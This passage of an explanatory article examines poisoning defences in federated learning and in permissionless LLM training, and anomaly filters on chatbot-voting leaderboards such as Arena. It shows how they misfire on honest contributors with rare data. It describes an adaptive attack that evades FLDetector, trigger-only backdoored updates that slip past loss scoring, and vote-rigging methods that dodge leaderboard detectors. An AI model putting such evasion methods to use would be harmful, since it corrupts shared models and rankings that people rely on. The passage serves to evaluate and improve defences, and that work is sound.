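The filter catches every attacker and flags 9 of the 95 honest clinics, a false-positive rate of 9.5 per cent. Only 5 of its 14 flags are correct, and it removes 60 per cent of the clinics that correctly label the rare disease, even though its detection and false-positive rates both look good. Dropping 14 clinics at random would have removed 14 per cent of that group on average.

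Average accuracy may even rise. The next table uses invented accuracies for a test set of 10,000 images, 100 of which show the rare disease.

| Method | Common diseases | Rare disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88% | 50% | 87.6% |
| Filter | 89% | 60% | 88.7% |
| Oracle | 88% | 85% | 88.0% |

Here the filter scores higher than the oracle on average because it also removed four careless clinics. But its model scores 25 points lower on the rare disease, where it gains only 10 points over the plain average, compared with the oracle's 35.

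These small groups also make the results uncertain. If a filter flags three of five unusual clinics, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true flagging rate runs from 15 to 95 per cent. If it catches all five attackers, its true detection rate could still be as low as 48 per cent. The number of test images also limits precision. A measured accuracy of 60 per cent is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 images of the disease, and by about 30 with ten.

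### What happened when researchers re-tested defences

Published evaluations rarely come close to this standard. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed, about half used IID data, and only 4 per cent reported results for individual contributors. Evaluations on non-IID data are also hard to compare, because papers don't always state how strongly their contributors differ. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* had to use "non-IID" for everything from slight differences to contributors with only a few classes each.

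Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences, including FLDetector, which predicts each contributor's next update from earlier ones and removes contributors whose updates don't match. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, when the attackers didn't adapt to it. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset already divided by writer, it missed every attacker.

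They then designed an attack tailored to this defence. Each hostile contributor works out the update that the server expects and adds a disturbance about as large as the typical prediction error. The table shows the results with 20 per cent of contributors hostile and one gradient step per round.

| Dataset | Honest contributors removed | Hostile contributors missed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% |
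| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST, using the defence was worse than having none. With 100 contributors, it would remove 36 of the 80 honest ones and keep all 20 attackers, raising the hostile share from 20 to 31 per cent.

The way researchers divide the data can matter as much as the attack. One common method sorts contributors into groups whose members have nearly identical data, and gives everyone about the same number of images. Another, the Dirichlet split, draws each contributor's mix of classes at random, so both the classes and the amounts vary, as they do in FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, using the strongest differences between contributors that they tried with each method. Without an attack, accuracy was 84 per cent with the grouped split and 86 per cent with the Dirichlet split. The same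 attack reduced accuracy to 75 and 59 per cent respectively, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51 per cent with the Dirichlet split. Testing only the grouped split and the weaker attack would therefore have made the trimmed mean look much safer.

Even the Dirichlet split is a weak test for rare data. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so dividing the images unevenly among contributors produces unusual contributors but no rare classes. Adding grain to ordinary images, as Wu and colleagues did, doesn't create rare classes either.

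Khan and colleagues did create an imbalance in one experiment, by removing 90 per cent of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on the balanced data. This apparent gain in robustness came from the large class, whose results masked the damage to the other nine. The average of the ten classes' separate accuracies was only 27 per cent.

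A defence can also seem more effective than it is when it is compared with a poor baseline. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent over 2,000 rounds of a slow training method. With a faster method that needed only 50 rounds, the same attack reduced accuracy from 98 to 96 per cent, which left little for a defence to repair. In one test, FedRecover, which tries to undo an attack afterwards, reached about 76 per cent accuracy, while retraining from the beginning without the attackers reached about 80 per cent with the same amount of communication.

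### Open training runs

Experiments with simulated attackers can't show how people behave when anyone may join and earn money. Two language-model runs provide some evidence. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system that they used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model with unvetted participants, or peers. It gives peer p's update Δₚ the score

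loss(θ) − loss(θ − βΔₚ)

where θ is the current model, β is a small step size, and the system measures both losses on a random sample of training text. The score is therefore the amount of loss that the update removes. Because it varies a lot from round to round, Gauntlet only uses it to rank the peers, and combines their rankings over time.

The system also gives each peer its own text to train on. A peer's update should lower the loss on that text more than on other text, and if its updates repeatedly don't, the peer is probably copying somebody else's work. In each round, the 15 peers with the best combined scores get equal weight and the rest get none.

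The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. But no run simply averaged the same peers' updates, so it is unknown how much the scoring contributed. The controlled simulations covered a peer that processed twice as much data and a peer that had fallen three rounds behind. Neither was hostile, and according to the paper, the system may fail to detect some malicious peers.

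Covenant-72B used a version of the same system on a much larger scale. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peers over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at each step and 16.9 contributed to the model. The system limited each round to 20 contributors and deliberately kept spare peers available, so the difference of 7.5 is not a count of bad peers. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent.

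This is good evidence that open participation can produce a competent model, but almost no evidence about rare contributions, because the organisers supplied the text and didn't track such contributions in either run. The main results for Covenant-72B don't include the number of hostile peers or the number of honest peers wrongly rejected, and benchmark scores can't rule out a backdoor.

If the clinics used a loss score like this, the result would depend on how common the rare disease is in the sample. Suppose a specialist's update lowers the loss on the rare disease by 0.5 and raises it by 0.01 on everything else, while an ordinary clinic's update lowers the loss on common diseases by 0.01 and does not change it on the rare one. If the rare disease makes up 1 per cent of the sample, the specialist scores −0.005 and the ordinary clinic +0.010. At 5 per cent, the specialist scores +0.016,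 which is higher than the ordinary clinic's score. In either case, the score would not penalize a poisoned update that affects only inputs with a trigger.

### Filters for bots and careless voters

Preference platforms have dealt with unreliable contributors for longer. Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, supplied the votes and the flagged bot data that Driss and colleagues used. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put Arena's annual revenue at $100 million.

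Arena's early test for anomalous users compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for scientific questions, adopts the test and gives the formula:

p = (earlier votes at least as high as this one + 1) / (earlier votes + 1)

The platform adds up −2 ln p over the user's votes and checks the total at five random points. It flags the user if the total exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of votes.

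Suppose 80 per cent of earlier voters preferred the stronger model in every pair, and a vote for the weaker model counts as the higher value. Each vote for a weaker model then adds about 3.2 to the total, and each vote for a stronger one adds nothing. After 50 votes, at a significance level of 0.1, the threshold is about 131, which takes 41 votes for weaker models to reach. Someone who clicks at random will choose the weaker model about 25 times and pass, but an honest person with unusual taste who chooses it 45 times will fail.

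The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), evaluated the test on 25 anomalous users, identified by hand, and 25 normal ones. It reports a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a true-negative rate of 60 to 70 per cent, but its counts at the 0.1 level don't match the standard definitions of those rates. The test flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous users, or 52 per cent, and one of the 25 normal ones, so 93 per cent of its flags were correct.

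Half the people in that evaluation were anomalous, which is unlikely on a real platform. If 200 of 10,000 users were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag 104 of them along with 392 normal users, so only about one flag in five would be right. This estimate is shaky because the error rate for normal users comes from a single mistake among 25 people. The anomalous users were also easy cases, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times, and the evaluation had no separate group of careful people with minority tastes.

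Later studies focused on attackers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could change a leading model's rank on a platform without defences. The detector it proposes relies on honest users having similar preferences. In simulations, the detector identified attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking then easily avoided it. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking helped expose them, but everyone else saw the inaccurate ranking too. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

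Discarding surprising votes is a cruder option. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a filter removed votes for a model when its opponent was expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time, but attackers could still raise a model by more than six places in the ranking. If the favourite in a pair wins 75 per cent of honest votes, this filter also deletes the other 25 per cent.

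Agreement between voters isn't a reliable check on individual votes either. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four motivated students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement never rose above 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Replacing 10 per cent of Arena's votes with random ones moved two of three models by five places. Zhao and colleagues found such votes hard to distinguish from honest differences of opinion. They suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, since people agree more about that than about single answers.

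### Private data and the limits of checking

In federated learning the server can't inspect the clinics' images, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that privacy protections can make attacks and non-malicious failures harder to detect and correct. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum. The server then can't compare individual clinics' updates, so it can't run most of the filters described here or count how many specialists they remove.

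In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) used a tiny example in which six contributors trained a model to answer 1 if at least one of two inputs was 1. Only one contributor had examples of a particular combination of inputs, and these made up half its data. There were no attackers, but Krum and the trimmed mean both kept the model from learning from these examples. Accuracy on that contributor's data fell from 100 to 50 per cent, while accuracy on everyone's data together fell only to 92 per cent.

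As in the earlier proof with identical updates, the server can't tell whether this contributor is right. If the task had been to copy one of the two inputs, the same answer of 1 could have been wrong, with no change in the other five contributors' data. Rance and Svoboda conclude that no filter that relies only on the updates can always accept honest rare data and reject every attack. The result doesn't rule out defences that use outside information, such as a trusted set.

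They also tested a defence that measures fairness directly and rejects updates that widen the accuracy gap between chosen groups. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed to create such a gap widened it by 85 points without a defence and by 0.3 points with this one. In another small example, however, the defence rejected an honest contributor with unique data, and accuracy on that contributor's data fell from 100 to 75 per cent. Learning something new can make a model less fair for a few rounds before it becomes fairer, and a check after each round penalises that temporary loss of fairness.

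A small gap isn't enough by itself. Against the same attack, Krum kept the increase to 6 points, but overall accuracy fell from 92 to 64 per cent. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who divide the work, with some adding noise to their updates and others falsifying recorded characteristics such as sex to make the model unfair. A test should therefore include both kinds of attack and report each group's accuracy as well as the gap. GuardFed checks updates against a small clean dataset on the server and can enlarge that dataset with synthetic examples. Synthetic images are unlikely to help with a disease missing from the clean ones.

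Adding random noise to updates, another way to protect privacy, can hurt rare groups even if the server rejects nobody. Suppose all 100 clinics send 1 for a parameter that governs common diseases. For a parameter that governs the rare disease, the five unusual clinics send 1 and the rest send 0. The averages are 1 and 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 barely affects the first average but is as large as the second. In Rance and Svoboda's tests on census records, a defence that shortened updates and added noise widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon groups by a median of 52 points. Krum widened it by 0.5 points and the trimmed mean by 2.

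The clinics could instead test the finished model on their own patients and report only its accuracy for each disease. This would reveal much less than sharing images, and would show the server that the unusual clinics' patients were getting wrong diagnoses. But the five hostile clinics could claim that the same model works perfectly, so the server would still need verified images from outside both groups.
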